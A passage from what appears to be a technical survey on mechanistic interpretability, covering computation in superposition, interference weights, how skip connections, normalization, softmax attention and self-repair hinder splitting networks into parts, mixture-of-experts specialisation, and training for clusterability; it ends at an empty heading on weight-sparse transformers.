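With one active circuit, the average circuit beat a simple guess for four of the five rotations, but all 557 circuits beat it only for the first two. With three active circuits, at least one circuit failed at the first rotation. The errors grew faster than the calculation predicts because of a feedback loop the authors call a seizure. Noise that gets past a switch turns on neurons that should be off, and those neurons let through more noise, which turns on still more neurons.

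One author later commented that the calculation works when *T*(*d*/*D*)² is below 0.004. That limits this network to 250 circuits, the same number that would fit without sharing. If the same limit holds for wider networks, one with 10,000 neurons per layer could hold 25,000 such circuits, compared with 2,500 without sharing. Sharing weights would therefore let more circuits fit only in wide networks, unless the network corrects errors more actively than this one did.

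### Lower bounds

A cleverer construction could do better, but only up to a point. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove this by counting functions. Suppose one architecture must be able to compute any list of *m*′ ANDs, in any order, depending on how someone sets its weights. If the weights take up *B* bits, they have at most 2^*B* settings, so the architecture can compute at most 2^*B* functions. The outputs can come in *m*′! different orders, so

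*B* ≥ log₂(*m*′!)

For a million ANDs, this is about 18.5 million bits. Holding them in a single square matrix of 8-bit weights would take about 1,500 neurons. The number of neurons must grow at least as fast as √(*m*′ log *m*′), and a similar bound holds for networks that make mistakes on some inputs. Adler and Shavit give a construction that needs only slightly more, of order √*m*′ · log *m*′. Storing which of the *m*′ results are true, without computing them, takes on the order of log *m*′ dimensions.

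The bound applies to architectures that can compute any list on demand, so one particular list may need far fewer neurons. Computing all pairs is a single fixed task with no list to specify, which helps explain why Hänni and colleagues needed so few neurons.

### What packing means for a split

The weights of a packed network are a sum with one term per circuit, so each circuit is a distinct part of the network. Bushnaq and Mendel suggested that a suitable method might recover the circuits from this sum, and parameter decomposition tries to do this.

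No partition of the neurons can recover the circuits, because the average neuron in the example belongs to 13 of them. A cover could correctly list the 24 neurons in each circuit, but it wouldn't separate a neuron's roles in different circuits.

Overlap in neurons is also uninformative. In any layer, about 13% of pairs of circuits share four of their combined 44 neurons, a Jaccard index of 0.09, and the other pairs share none. The average index is 0.012, exactly the chance level for sets of 24 neurons out of 1,000. The construction assigns neurons without regard to what the circuits compute, so two circuits that rotate by the same angle overlap no more often than any other two. In a trained network, related circuits might even overlap less than unrelated ones, because interference does the most harm between circuits that are often active together, and training should tend to separate them.

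Ablation would be more informative here. Removing one circuit's 24 neurons from a layer destroys that circuit. About 74 other circuits lose one of the six copies of each of their neurons, and the remaining 480 or so lose nothing. The removal is therefore fairly specific, even though almost every neuron is shared. Removing many circuits at once would be less specific, because more of the others would lose several copies.

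This depends on each circuit using only a small fraction of the neurons. Linda, who co-wrote *Circuits in Superposition 2*, expects circuits to be this sparse in any network that computes in superposition over several layers, because a connection that carries signal also carries noise. In her preliminary experiments, trained one-layer networks spread each circuit over many neurons, but used few neurons per circuit once she added noise to the inputs.

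Real circuits may also be less tidy than packed ones. Bushnaq and Mendel point out that a single neuron of a small network could correspond to neurons in several layers of the large network, so someone who examined one layer at a time would find many half-finished computations.

### Interference weights

Suppose a researcher has found the right features in two neighbouring layers and wants to describe the network by the connections between those features. Combining the weights with the feature directions gives one connection for each pair of features. Many of these connections exist only because the directions overlap. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*.

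In the pentagon, the network has to pass on five features unchanged, which takes five connections of strength 1. The matrix *W*ᵀ*W* also contains ten connections of strength 0.31 and ten of −0.81. These 20 by-products outnumber the real connections four to one, and half of them are almost as strong. With ten million features in each layer, there would be 10¹⁴ connections to sort through.

Interference weights do nothing useful for the task, but they do affect the output. Some researchers suspect that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a network fail. Attribution graphs avoid most interference weights by including only the features active on one prompt. A global description has to hold for every input, so it can't avoid them this way. Olah and colleagues think these weights may be the main obstacle to such a description.

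Olah and colleagues discuss two definitions. One compares the observed connections with ideal ones, which training would produce if every feature had its own dimension, and treats the difference as interference. The other removes one connection at a time and counts it as real if the loss gets worse. Both are too expensive for a large model, because they require optimising or testing every pair of features. Olah and colleagues therefore tried four cheaper measures on toy models:

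| Measure | A connection is more likely to be real if |
|---|---|
| Size | it is strong |
| Expected attribution | its average effect is large |
| Target-weighted attribution | it has large effects on strongly active features |
| Frequency | it often has an effect |

The measures looked more promising when judged by how much useful weight they kept than by how many real connections they found, because some real connections hardly matter. Size alone isn't enough to tell real weights from interference weights. In one toy model with 128 features in 16 dimensions, the two overlapped in strength, as they seem to in language models.

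Comparing two toy models trained with different seeds can also help distinguish real connections from interference, because the real connections tend to agree across models while the interference is mostly independent. In large models, this would first require matching features between the two models, but many dictionary features don't recur even between two dictionaries for the same model.

Olah and colleagues call all of this preliminary. They think people studying a model's alignment can probably ignore interference weights for the most part, but they are not fully convinced. The definitions also assume the features have been identified correctly. If a feature is slightly wrong, some connections that look like interference may be useful.

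### Trained networks and the compressed-computation dispute

Training does produce shared codes in some small networks. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained networks, mostly with one hidden layer, on logical formulas. They found that the inputs to each AND shared a set of neurons, much as in the example with inputs 3 and 6. They could read these sets from the signs of the weights. Accuracy broke down when the formulas were too large for the sets to fit.

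Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, found a dense circuit, a different solution, in a network trained to compute the AND of every pair of inputs. For any pair, the neurons fall into four classes by how they respond to the two inputs, and a weighted sum of the classes approximates the AND.

The main dispute concerns a network that Braun and colleagues used to test parameter decomposition. It has 50 neurons and must output the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, most of which are zero at any time. Without sharing, it could compute 50 outputs perfectly and ignore the rest. For an active input between −1 and 1, an ignored output has an average squared error of 1/6, so the average over all outputs would be 1/12, or 0.083. The trained network had a lower error, so it seemed to compute in superposition.

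Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to an accident of the design. The network stores its inputs along random directions in a residual stream, and reading them out again mixes a little of each input into the other outputs. The neurons therefore have to produce

ReLU(*x*) + *Mx*

where the matrix *M* corrects for the mixing. When Bhagat and colleagues removed *M*, the network no longer beat 0.083 on sparse inputs. With larger mixing matrices the advantage grew, up to a point. A network trained with the mixing lost its advantage immediately when training continued without it.

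This also weakens some of the evidence for parameter decomposition. Braun and colleagues used this network to test whether superposed computations add up in the weights, and their result is much less relevant if the network doesn't compute in superposition.

A different training loss can make the same task produce computation in superposition. In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual stream and penalised the fourth power of each error instead of the square. Suppose a network can have errors of 0 and 0.8 on two outputs, or 0.6 on both. The squares add up to 0.64 in the first case and 0.72 in the second, so the squared loss favours ignoring one output. The fourth powers add up to 0.41 and 0.26, so the L⁴ loss favours computing both outputs imperfectly.

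Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's network learned only half of its 100 outputs when it was trained to minimize squared errors. When they used the fourth power of the errors instead, it learned all 100 about equally well, and its loss was about 26 times lower than that of the best solution they tried without sharing. Each input activates five to seven neurons, and each neuron serves ten to twelve inputs. When they moved the activations for one input onto the neurons of another, the strongest output was always the one for the second input.

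They also replaced the learned sets of neurons with designed ones that overlapped as little as possible, and described all the weights with three numbers. The loss rose by only 12%. As in the hand-built network, it hardly matters which inputs share a neuron.

Heimersheim is an author of both papers, and their findings are compatible. The original network probably doesn't compute in superposition, while the modified one probably does. But the modified network has a single layer, so it isn't subject to the noise that returns from inactive circuits. Language models also train on a different loss, and it is unclear whether that loss favours sharing weights in the same way.

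### Signs of packing in language models

Deep networks that compute in superposition need to remove interference without removing the features themselves. They should therefore react more strongly to a change along one feature's direction than to an equally large change along a mixture of two. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026), Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this by changing activations in an early layer and measuring how far they could go before a late layer changed substantially. They fitted the results to

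*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* = 1

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the changes along the two directions, each as a fraction of the change that is enough by itself. If *p* is 2, mixtures matter as much as single directions. If *p* is larger, mixtures need a bigger push.

For directions that represent a contrast, such as male and female, the median *p* in Gemma 2 9B was 2.3, and five other models gave similar results. Features from a sparse autoencoder gave about 2.2, and random directions gave about 2.0. The effect is small, since at 2.3 an even mixture needs a push only about 5% larger than a single direction does. In a toy model with known features, *p* was between 3 and 3.4, but it fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when the directions were somewhat wrong, so the true value in language models may be higher. However, the models might also have learned a general robustness to unusual activations, unrelated to superposition.

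Even if language models do pack their computations, they may be far from the limit. In *Rotations in Superposition*, Bushnaq reports that layers in models like GPT-2 small rarely seem to have more rank-one pieces than neurons, though these decomposition results are very early. He doubts that any current model comes close to one circuit per weight. Models can still memorise many facts, perhaps because the facts aren't independent. "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The capital of France is" both lead to "Paris", so the model could reuse one set of neurons for both.

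## Architectural properties that break the conditions

A network with spare capacity can still be hard to split, because its architecture lets parts affect each other even if they share no units. Skip connections, normalization, nonlinear functions and attention all make such interactions possible. Training determines how strong the interactions become, so they may be weak in a particular model.

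### Skip connections

The skip connections that form a transformer's residual stream break the condition of narrow interfaces because they keep a unit's output available to every later unit, not only to those in the next layer.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads followed by an MLP block. Counting each head as one reader, the possible direct connections are:

| From | To | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
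| Head | Head in a later layer | 9,504 |
| Head | MLP block in the same or a later layer | 936 |
| MLP block | Head in a later layer | 792 |
| MLP block | Later MLP block | 66 |
| All | | 11,298 |

In a strict chain, each layer's heads would feed only that layer's MLP block, and each block would feed only the next layer's heads. This would give 144 + 132 = 276 connections, about a fortieth as many.

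Counting connections more finely gives much higher totals. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) counts a head's query, key and value inputs separately and includes the embedding and the output, which gives 32,491 connections. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) also treats each unit as a separate node at every token, which gives about 590,000 connections for GPT-2 small and about 25.7 million for Llama 3 8B on the indirect-object task.

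*Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models*, a 2022 study of Meta's OPT models, looked for a place where only a few numbers pass from one part of the model to the next. The search over the whole model failed because of skip connections. Even if a block compresses 768 numbers to ten, the skip connection adds the original 768 back, so the block is not a bottleneck. When the study looked at single blocks without their skip connections, it found a narrower point in the MLP blocks but no clear one in the attention blocks.

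The architecture only makes these connections possible. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, measured how well each unit's output weights *W* match each later unit's input weights *R*:

*C* = ‖*RW*‖ / (‖*R*‖ ‖*W*‖)

*C* lies between 0 and 1. With randomly oriented weights, *C*² averages 1 divided by the width of the stream, so a typical *C* for GPT-2 small is about 0.036. Across seven trained models, 70–89% of head pairs were far from the chance level, some above it and others below. A model with random starting weights stays at the chance level, so this pattern comes from training. In the Pythia models, the pairs far above chance appeared within the first thousand training steps, and those far below it developed later.

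Some learned interfaces may be very narrow. Wang used the map to find a two-dimensional subspace of the residual stream. Deleting it destroyed 82–96% of the ability to continue repeated text in six models, so induction needs those two dimensions, although other information may also pass through them. The map shows only which connections are strong in the weights, and a model may hardly use some of them. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that ablating one layer of a language model usually affected only a few later layers. A researcher therefore has to test which of the 11,298 connections matter, for example by path patching, but doesn't have to explain them all.

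### Normalization

Most transformers rescale the residual stream before each head or MLP block uses it. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the stream's numbers and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm, a common variant, divides by their root mean square without subtracting the average. In both, the divisor depends on the sum of all the parts' contributions to the stream, so each part affects how strongly later units receive every other part.

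Suppose two parts write (3, 0) and (0, 4) to the stream, and normalization divides their sum by its length. The sum is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the normalized stream is (0.6, 0.8). Removing the second part changes the normalized stream to (1, 0). The first part's contribution rises from 0.6 to 1, even though it still writes (3, 0). The measured effect of ablating the second part therefore includes a change in the first part's contribution.

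The effect is small when a part contributes little to the total. With 100 equally large parts at right angles, removing one increases the others by only 0.5%. Removing 50 increases the rest by 41%, and removing 90 more than triples them. Normalization is a minor problem when ablating single heads, but it becomes serious when testing a small circuit with everything else set to zero. Mean ablation should be less affected, because the averages still contribute to the stream's norm.

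Some neurons seem to work mostly by lengthening the residual stream, which shrinks the other contributions. Confidence neurons in the last MLP block do this by writing large vectors that change the scores of all words about equally, which makes the model less confident. A researcher who looked only at which words such a neuron favours would conclude that it does almost nothing.

The most direct remedy is to remove the normalization. In *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, Heimersheim (2024) did this for GPT-2 small with 500 million tokens of further training. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced the changing divisor with a constant equal to its average over many tokens. Replacing every divisor at once ruins the model, so they removed one normalization step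 at a time and trained the model briefly after each. An extra loss term kept the stream's size similar across tokens.

| Model | Loss without LayerNorm | Loss after ordinary fine-tuning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.080 | 3.013 | 0.067 |
| GPT-2 medium | 2.764 | 2.739 | 0.025 |
| GPT-2 large | 2.638 | 2.624 | 0.014 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.505 | 2.480 | 0.025 |

These losses were measured on web text similar to the training data. The average increase in loss is small, but longer training did not remove it. The models also became overconfident. In GPT-2 medium, the average entropy of the predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and ablating the confidence neurons no longer had any effect. GPT-2 XL failed badly on a few sequences from a broader dataset, which raised its average loss on that dataset to 130. Training was sometimes unstable, and the larger models needed a lot of tuning.

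Direct logit attribution, a common method, estimates a head's direct effect on the output by treating LayerNorm's divisor as constant. In the original GPT-2 small, its average error was 49% of the average true effect, and removing LayerNorm reduced the error to zero. Attribution patching was no more accurate on the indirect-object task without LayerNorm, so its errors there must come mainly from other nonlinearities.

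Researchers can instead keep the model as it is and fix each LayerNorm divisor at its value from the intact run. This takes much less compute, but it leaves out real interactions that pass through the divisor. A model without LayerNorm has no such interactions, but it is a different model, so anything learned from it needs to be checked in the original.

### Nonlinear functions

Nonlinear functions prevent the effects of parts from adding up. In the earlier example of a ReLU neuron that receives 2 from one part and −3 from another, ReLU(2 − 3) is 0, while ReLU(2) + ReLU(−3) is 2.

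The first part's effect therefore depends on whether one adds it or removes it. Adding it to a neuron with no other input raises the output from 0 to 2. Removing it from the intact neuron changes nothing. The difference between the two effects is the interaction:

interaction = *Y*(both) − *Y*(first only) − *Y*(second only) + *Y*(neither)

This gives 0 − 2 − 0 + 0 = −2. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that activation patching involves the same interaction term. Copying a corrupted activation into a clean run measures a unit's own effect plus its interaction with the rest of the model. Copying a clean activation into a corrupted run measures only the unit's own effect. Skip connections make the interaction hard to avoid, since part of the signal always goes around the patched unit and combines with its output later.

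The two kinds of patching can rank heads very differently. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between them was 0.996 on a grammar task whose clean and corrupted prompts differ in a single word. On the indirect-object task, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. With three unrelated names in GPT-2 medium, it was only 0.15. Interactions grow with the difference between the prompts and vanish if the later layers respond linearly over that range.

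Very similar prompts are therefore a possible remedy, but they can hide parts of the mechanism. One of the four induction heads ranks second with unrelated names, where no name occurs twice, but none of the four would make the top 26 with swapped names, where the second name still occurs twice.

Interactions also explain why ablating more heads can do less damage. Ablating the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit lowered the score gap between the right and wrong names by 4.75 on average, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raise the gap by 1.44 when the circuit is intact and lower it by 1.08 when the circuit is ablated. A faithfulness test measures only the first of these effects.

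Benchmarks built from compiled models are poor tests of this problem, because a method that finds the right circuit in a compiled model may still fail on a trained one. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no interactions in 99 of 129 small transformers compiled from known programs, because compilation stores each variable in its own dimensions.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) sorts the interactions between a unit's inputs into three types: AND gates, which need both inputs; OR gates, where either input is enough (as with interchangeable neurons); and ADDER gates, where the effects add. On the indirect-object task, the OR gates mostly combined functions in nearby layers, while the ADDER gates combined early functions with much later ones.

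Nonlinear functions can also help with interpretation. Olah argues that an activation function makes the directions of individual neurons useful to the network, so features are more likely to line up with neurons. He compares this to a processor whose operations act on bytes, which makes programs more likely to keep related information together. Removing every nonlinear function would make effects additive, but it would also remove this reason for single neurons to have a meaning.

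### Softmax attention

Attention has its own nonlinear function, the softmax. For each earlier token, a head computes a score, takes its exponential and divides by the sum of all the exponentials to get the token's weight. The weights add up to 1, so changing the score of one token changes the weight of every other token.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 2 | 1 | 0 |
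| Original weights | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Scores after an ablation | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Weights after the ablation | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 |

Here the ablated part affected only the score of token 1, but after the ablation the head copies more than twice as much from token 2. This breaks specificity, because removing a part that finds one piece of information also amplifies whatever the head reads elsewhere.

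Attention scores are products of queries and keys, which creates another interaction. Suppose one part supplies a query of 1 and another a key of 1, so the score is 1. Removing either part or both lowers the score to 0, so the separate effects add up to 2 but the joint effect is 1. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found this pattern in the indirect-object circuit. They tested 36 pairs, each consisting of a head that steers attention away from the repeated name and a head that supplies its information. In every pair, ablating the supplying head made the other head less effective.

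The usual remedy is to freeze the attention weights at their values from the intact run. The rest of the head is linear, so contributions through it add up exactly. As with attribution graphs, the explanation then leaves out how the attention weights were computed. Olah notes that linearity lets researchers describe all the operations of attention-only transformers in terms of their inputs and outputs, but he regards these models as a special case. Normal language models also have MLP blocks.

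### Self-repair

In self-repair, ablating one unit causes other units to compensate for part of the loss. Ablation then underestimates what the unit does, so a minimality test may discard the unit.

McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layers and saw a later layer compensate, which they called the Hydra effect. It occurred even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and might have taught a model to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that models of several sizes and families also compensate when a single attention head is ablated. Pythia-1B compensated for the loss of many late heads on the tokens where those heads matter most, but only partly.

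In the indirect-object circuit, simple ablation understates the effect of the name movers. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three, and the score gap fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues held the backups at their original outputs, the gap fell by a further 0.57. Without the backups' response, removing the name movers would therefore have reduced the gap by about 0.85 rather than 0.28. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

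Normalization explains some of this. In the example with (3, 0) and (0, 4), suppose the output is the sum of the two normalized numbers. The second part contributes 0.8 of the total of 1.4, but removing it lowers the total by only 0.4, because the first part grows from 0.6 to 1.0. Still, when Gong and colleagues froze the normalization, the backups kept about 80% of their increase in importance.

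Other self-repair comes from heads that normally lower the correct answer's score. *Copy Suppression* (2023) traces 39% of the self-repair on the indirect-object task to two such heads. They suppress words that the model is already predicting, so they suppress the answer less when the name movers are removed.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, think that self-repair in general works this way. They studied how four language models judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two core neurons carry about half of the effect. Ahmad and colleagues changed the cores' activations in steps and measured how much other units contributed to the right answer:

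contribution = own + *γλ*

Here *λ* is 1 when a core neuron has its normal value, −1 when it has the value for the opposite answer, and 0 halfway between. If *own* is 1 and *γ* is −2, the unit contributes −1 in the intact model and 1 at the midpoint. The unit follows the same rule throughout, even though it seems to switch from opposing the answer to supporting it. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a negative *γ* a counterweight.

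Of 81 units after the cores, 52 were counterweights and 16 had a reliably positive *γ*. The lines also predicted the effects of intermediate changes that Ahmad and colleagues had left out of the fit. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. These results come mainly from one task, and they chose units whose output weights favour or suppress words related to truth, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

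Their scale also shows why different ablations give different results. Suppose a core neuron has a value of 6 on true statements and 4 on false ones. Replacing its value on a true statement with the average of 5 puts it at *λ* = 0, which removes the information about the answer. Setting it to zero puts it at *λ* = −5, far beyond the *λ* = −1 of a false statement. The counterweights then respond to a strong signal that the statement is false, which a researcher could mistake for a response to missing information.

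The indirect-object circuit probably contains both counterweights and dormant backups. Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test there follow their rule, and all seven are counterweights. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that one backup head's effect went from −0.36 to 0.24 when the name movers were removed, as expected of a counterweight. Another's went from 0.05 to 0.31, which looks more like a backup that was nearly idle. Three of the four backups that most resemble name movers hardly changed. These results come from different kinds of ablation, which may explain part of the disagreement.

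An ordinary search can find a counterweight because it has an effect in the intact model, although that effect may look harmful. A fully dormant backup looks like an irrelevant unit until the main mechanism is removed. Gong and colleagues therefore ablate every candidate twice, once with the main heads present and once with them removed, and rank the candidates by how much their effect grows. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model.

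This remedy requires already knowing the main mechanism. It also worked much less well in 12 tests with several kinds of heads, where the rank correlation between a head's growth and the repair it carried out averaged 0.12. For a new circuit, it would be safer to remove groups of heads together and check how far the joint effect differs from the sum of their individual effects.

The architecture makes some self-repair inevitable, because normalization always rescales what remains after a part is removed. Training produces backups and suppressing heads, but nothing in a transformer requires them, so another model that does the same task might have none.

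### Convolutional and vision networks

Other families have different combinations of these properties:

| Network | Skip connections | Divisor changes with the input | Softmax attention | Reuses weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | Yes | No | No | At every image position |
| GPT-2, BERT, DeiT | Yes | Yes | Yes | At every token or image patch |
| Plain recurrent network | No | No | No | At every step |
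| Mamba-style state-space model | Yes | Yes | No | At every step |

Convolutional networks should be easier to split in some respects. Their filters cover only a small area, so nearby units affect each other first. With 3×3 filters and no downsampling, a unit's influence reaches a 21×21 area after ten layers, whereas attention can connect any two positions in one layer. ResNet-34 also uses batch normalization. As Baroni and colleagues point out, its divisor is fixed after training, so one can merge it into the neighbouring weights. This removes the coupling through the size of the sum without retraining.

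Despite these advantages, ResNet-34 failed every test in Lee and colleagues' experiments, while BERT-small, which has every source of coupling in the table, passed one. The number of sources of coupling therefore can't explain the failures by itself. Shared image features may also be a cause. Recognizing most classes of photographs requires detecting edges, curves and textures, and separate detectors for each class would waste units. The architecture allows separate detectors, but little in training favors them.

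Polysemantic neurons also occur in networks without skip connections or attention. InceptionV1 has neither, yet some of its neurons respond to both cats and cars.

### Recurrent and state-space models

A recurrent network keeps a list of numbers, its state, and updates it with the same weights at every step:

*h*ₜ = *f*(*Ah*ₜ₋₁ + *Bx*ₜ)

Here *x*ₜ is the input at step *t*, *h*ₜ is the state after that step, and *f* is a nonlinear function. The state is a narrow interface in time, because all the information the network keeps about the first 1,000 words has to pass through it, and it may be only a few hundred numbers. A transformer stores keys and values for every earlier token, so its memory grows with the text.

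Splitting such a network by function is harder. The same weight may help detect the subject early in a sentence and the verb later, so the parts for both jobs must include it. Ablating the weight removes both uses. Ablating a unit's activation at only one step would separate the two uses, but that would no longer be a split of the network's weights.

Reusing weights at every step can also give a weak connection a large effect. Suppose one unit stays at 1 and adds 0.1 at every step to a second unit, which keeps a running total. The effect is 0.1 after one step and 1 after ten. A researcher who drops small weights would discard this connection, even though it matters a lot over a long sequence. The test has to cover sequences as long as those the network will process.

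State-space models also carry a state from step to step, but they update it linearly. With fixed coefficients, the contributions of different inputs add up exactly. If the state keeps 90% of its value at each step, an input still has 35% of its original effect after ten steps, regardless of the inputs in between. In newer models such as Mamba, the coefficients depend on the current input, so one word can make the model keep or erase what it has stored. Effects then add up only if the coefficients are frozen, and an explanation that freezes them leaves out how the inputs determine them. Mamba-style models also use a residual stream with normalization, so they have those problems too.

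There is little evidence on how well recurrent and state-space models split. *Decomposing a Recurrent Neural Network into Modules for Enabling Reusability and Replacement* reports good translations from recombined modules, which supports faithfulness but doesn't show that removing a module harms only its own task. The tests by Lee and colleagues and by Li and Subramani include neither kind of model, so there is no direct comparison with transformers on overlap or specificity.

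### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts transformer, each layer has many smaller MLP blocks, called experts, in place of one large block. A router scores the experts for each token and uses only the highest-scoring ones:

*y* = *g*₁*E*₁(*x*) + *g*₂*E*₂(*x*) + … + *g*ₙ*E*ₙ(*x*)

The weight *g* is zero for every expert that the router doesn't choose. The architecture therefore partitions the MLP neurons and guarantees that few experts are active on any token, but this doesn't show that each expert has a single function.

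*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) gives the best evidence that many experts do. It tested 12 models on how well a few neurons could identify each of 58 concepts, such as parts of speech or elements of code. Single neurons in experts did clearly better than those in ordinary MLP blocks. The advantage was larger in models that use a smaller share of their experts for each token, such as Qwen3-30B-A3B with about 6%, than in Mixtral-8x7B with 25%. The advantage also held when a model with 1 billion active parameters was compared with an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model of the same family.

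The comparison probably favours the experts somewhat. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues took the best layer and the best expert. A model with 16 layers of 64 experts has 1,024 candidates, while an ordinary model with 16 layers has 16, so the best score would be higher even if the neurons were equally good. They also tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, so the router had already done some of the sorting. Picking the best component on one set of data and scoring it on another, with equal numbers of candidates, would show how much of the advantage remains.

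Herbst and colleagues also had a language model describe hundreds of experts. They conclude that experts specialise in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, rather than broad subjects such as biology. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) is more sceptical, citing findings that experts often respond to unrelated things, that routing matches human subject areas only weakly, and that an expert's role changes with context. The two accounts are partly compatible, because an expert in closing brackets would be active in many subjects and so would look unspecialised to someone who sorted texts by subject.

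Even an expert with a clear function may be too small a part. A layer that uses 8 of 128 experts for each token can combine them in about 1.4 trillion ways. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) notes that functions arise from many experts working together across layers. It also cites work in which switching off individual experts reliably changed a model's behaviour, so some experts evidently matter on their own.

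The same study points out that circuit analysis and other methods for ordinary models do not transfer easily to mixture-of-experts models. The router is one likely reason. Suppose it scores three experts at 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9 and uses the top two. If an expert in an earlier layer added 0.2 to the second score, ablating it lowers that score to 1.8, and the third expert replaces the second. The measured effect then includes losing the second expert's output and gaining the third's. Attribution patching would miss the replacement, because a small change in the scores doesn't alter which experts the router picks.

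A researcher should ablate an expert twice, once with the routing held fixed and once with the routing recomputed. The first test measures what the expert itself contributes, and the second measures what would happen if an engineer deleted it. If the results differ greatly, the expert isn't a separate part in practice, even though it shares no neurons with the other experts.

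## Training networks that are easier to split

Developers who can still train or change a network can try to make it easier to split into parts. They can add a training objective that rewards clustering, force most of the weights to zero, or choose an architecture that keeps computations separate. Each approach lowers accuracy, uses more compute or takes more preparation, and parts with separate weights may still not do separate jobs.

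### Clusters in ordinary networks

Early work treated a network as a graph, with neurons as nodes and weights as connections. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) calls a network clusterable if its neurons fall into groups with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. The usual measure is the normalised cut, which adds up, over all groups, the share of each group's total connection weight that goes to neurons outside it. Lower values mean clearer groups. For example, if there are two groups and a tenth of each one's connection weight goes to the other, the cut is 0.2.

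In *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, Filan (2024) found that trained networks are typically more clusterable than networks with random starting weights, and often more clusterable than random networks with the same distribution of weights. This seems to require learning. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) reports no increase in clusterability after long training on random data that the network could not learn. Networks that memorised their data became about as clusterable as networks trained on pictures of clothing. Many of the groups mattered to performance or responded to consistent features of the input, but others did not.

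A network can be more clusterable than chance and still be far from separable. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, measure how much of a weight matrix lies inside the clusters:

*C* = (sum of *W*ᵢⱼ² over pairs *i*, *j* in the same cluster) / (sum of *W*ᵢⱼ² over all pairs)

*C* is 1 if no weights run between clusters, and about 1/*k* for *k* random clusters of equal size. When Golechha and colleagues divided a layer of an ordinary image classifier into two clusters, *C* was about 0.6, so about 40% of the squared weight ran between them. In the language model Pythia-70m, *C* was 0.24 for four clusters, slightly below the chance level of 0.25. Grouping weights by the similarity of their gradients helped a little in the image classifier. Clustering sorts neurons without changing the weights, so it cannot create a separation that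 the network lacks.

### Rewarding separation during training

Golechha and colleagues therefore added *C* to the training objective:

loss = cross-entropy − *λ* · (sum of *C* over the chosen matrices)

Cross-entropy is the ordinary prediction loss, and *λ* sets how much separation is worth. They simply divided the neurons into equal blocks, because a better initial clustering gave no lasting advantage. Two passes through the fine-tuning data were enough to raise *C* in Pythia-70m close to 1:

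| Clusters | Chance level | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

These scores overstate how isolated the clusters are, because squaring shrinks small weights relative to large ones. With four clusters, a typical weight between clusters is still about 11% as large as a typical weight inside one, and there are three times as many weights between clusters as inside them. The measure also covers only one matrix at a time. In the language models, training separated only the MLP matrices, so attention and the residual stream could still carry information between clusters.

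The clusters did not specialise more than those of ordinary networks. In the image classifier, one cluster was sufficient and necessary for recognising trucks, but arbitrary clusters in an ordinary classifier also specialised in certain classes. Neither version of a Gemma model fine-tuned on chemistry questions specialised by topic. In the modular GPT-2 model, no single cluster could make the right prediction on 80% of the examples. Another GPT-2 test is hard to use as evidence because the main text and the appendix contain opposite interpretations of the same plot.

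Circuits in the modular image classifier were about 38% smaller. The circuit for a class had on average 61% more parameters in the ordinary network than in the modular one. Deleting the connections between clusters cannot explain this difference. Golechha and colleagues count 1,024 such connections, and even the 3,072 that a 64-by-64 layer with four equal clusters would have are only about 1% of the network. They tested circuit size only on small image classifiers.

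The loss in accuracy depends on the model. A one-layer transformer with fully separate clusters solved modular addition completely, but the modular Gemma model did worse than the ordinary one. The paper's conclusion that performance did not fall therefore doesn't hold for Gemma.

### Weight-sparse transformers

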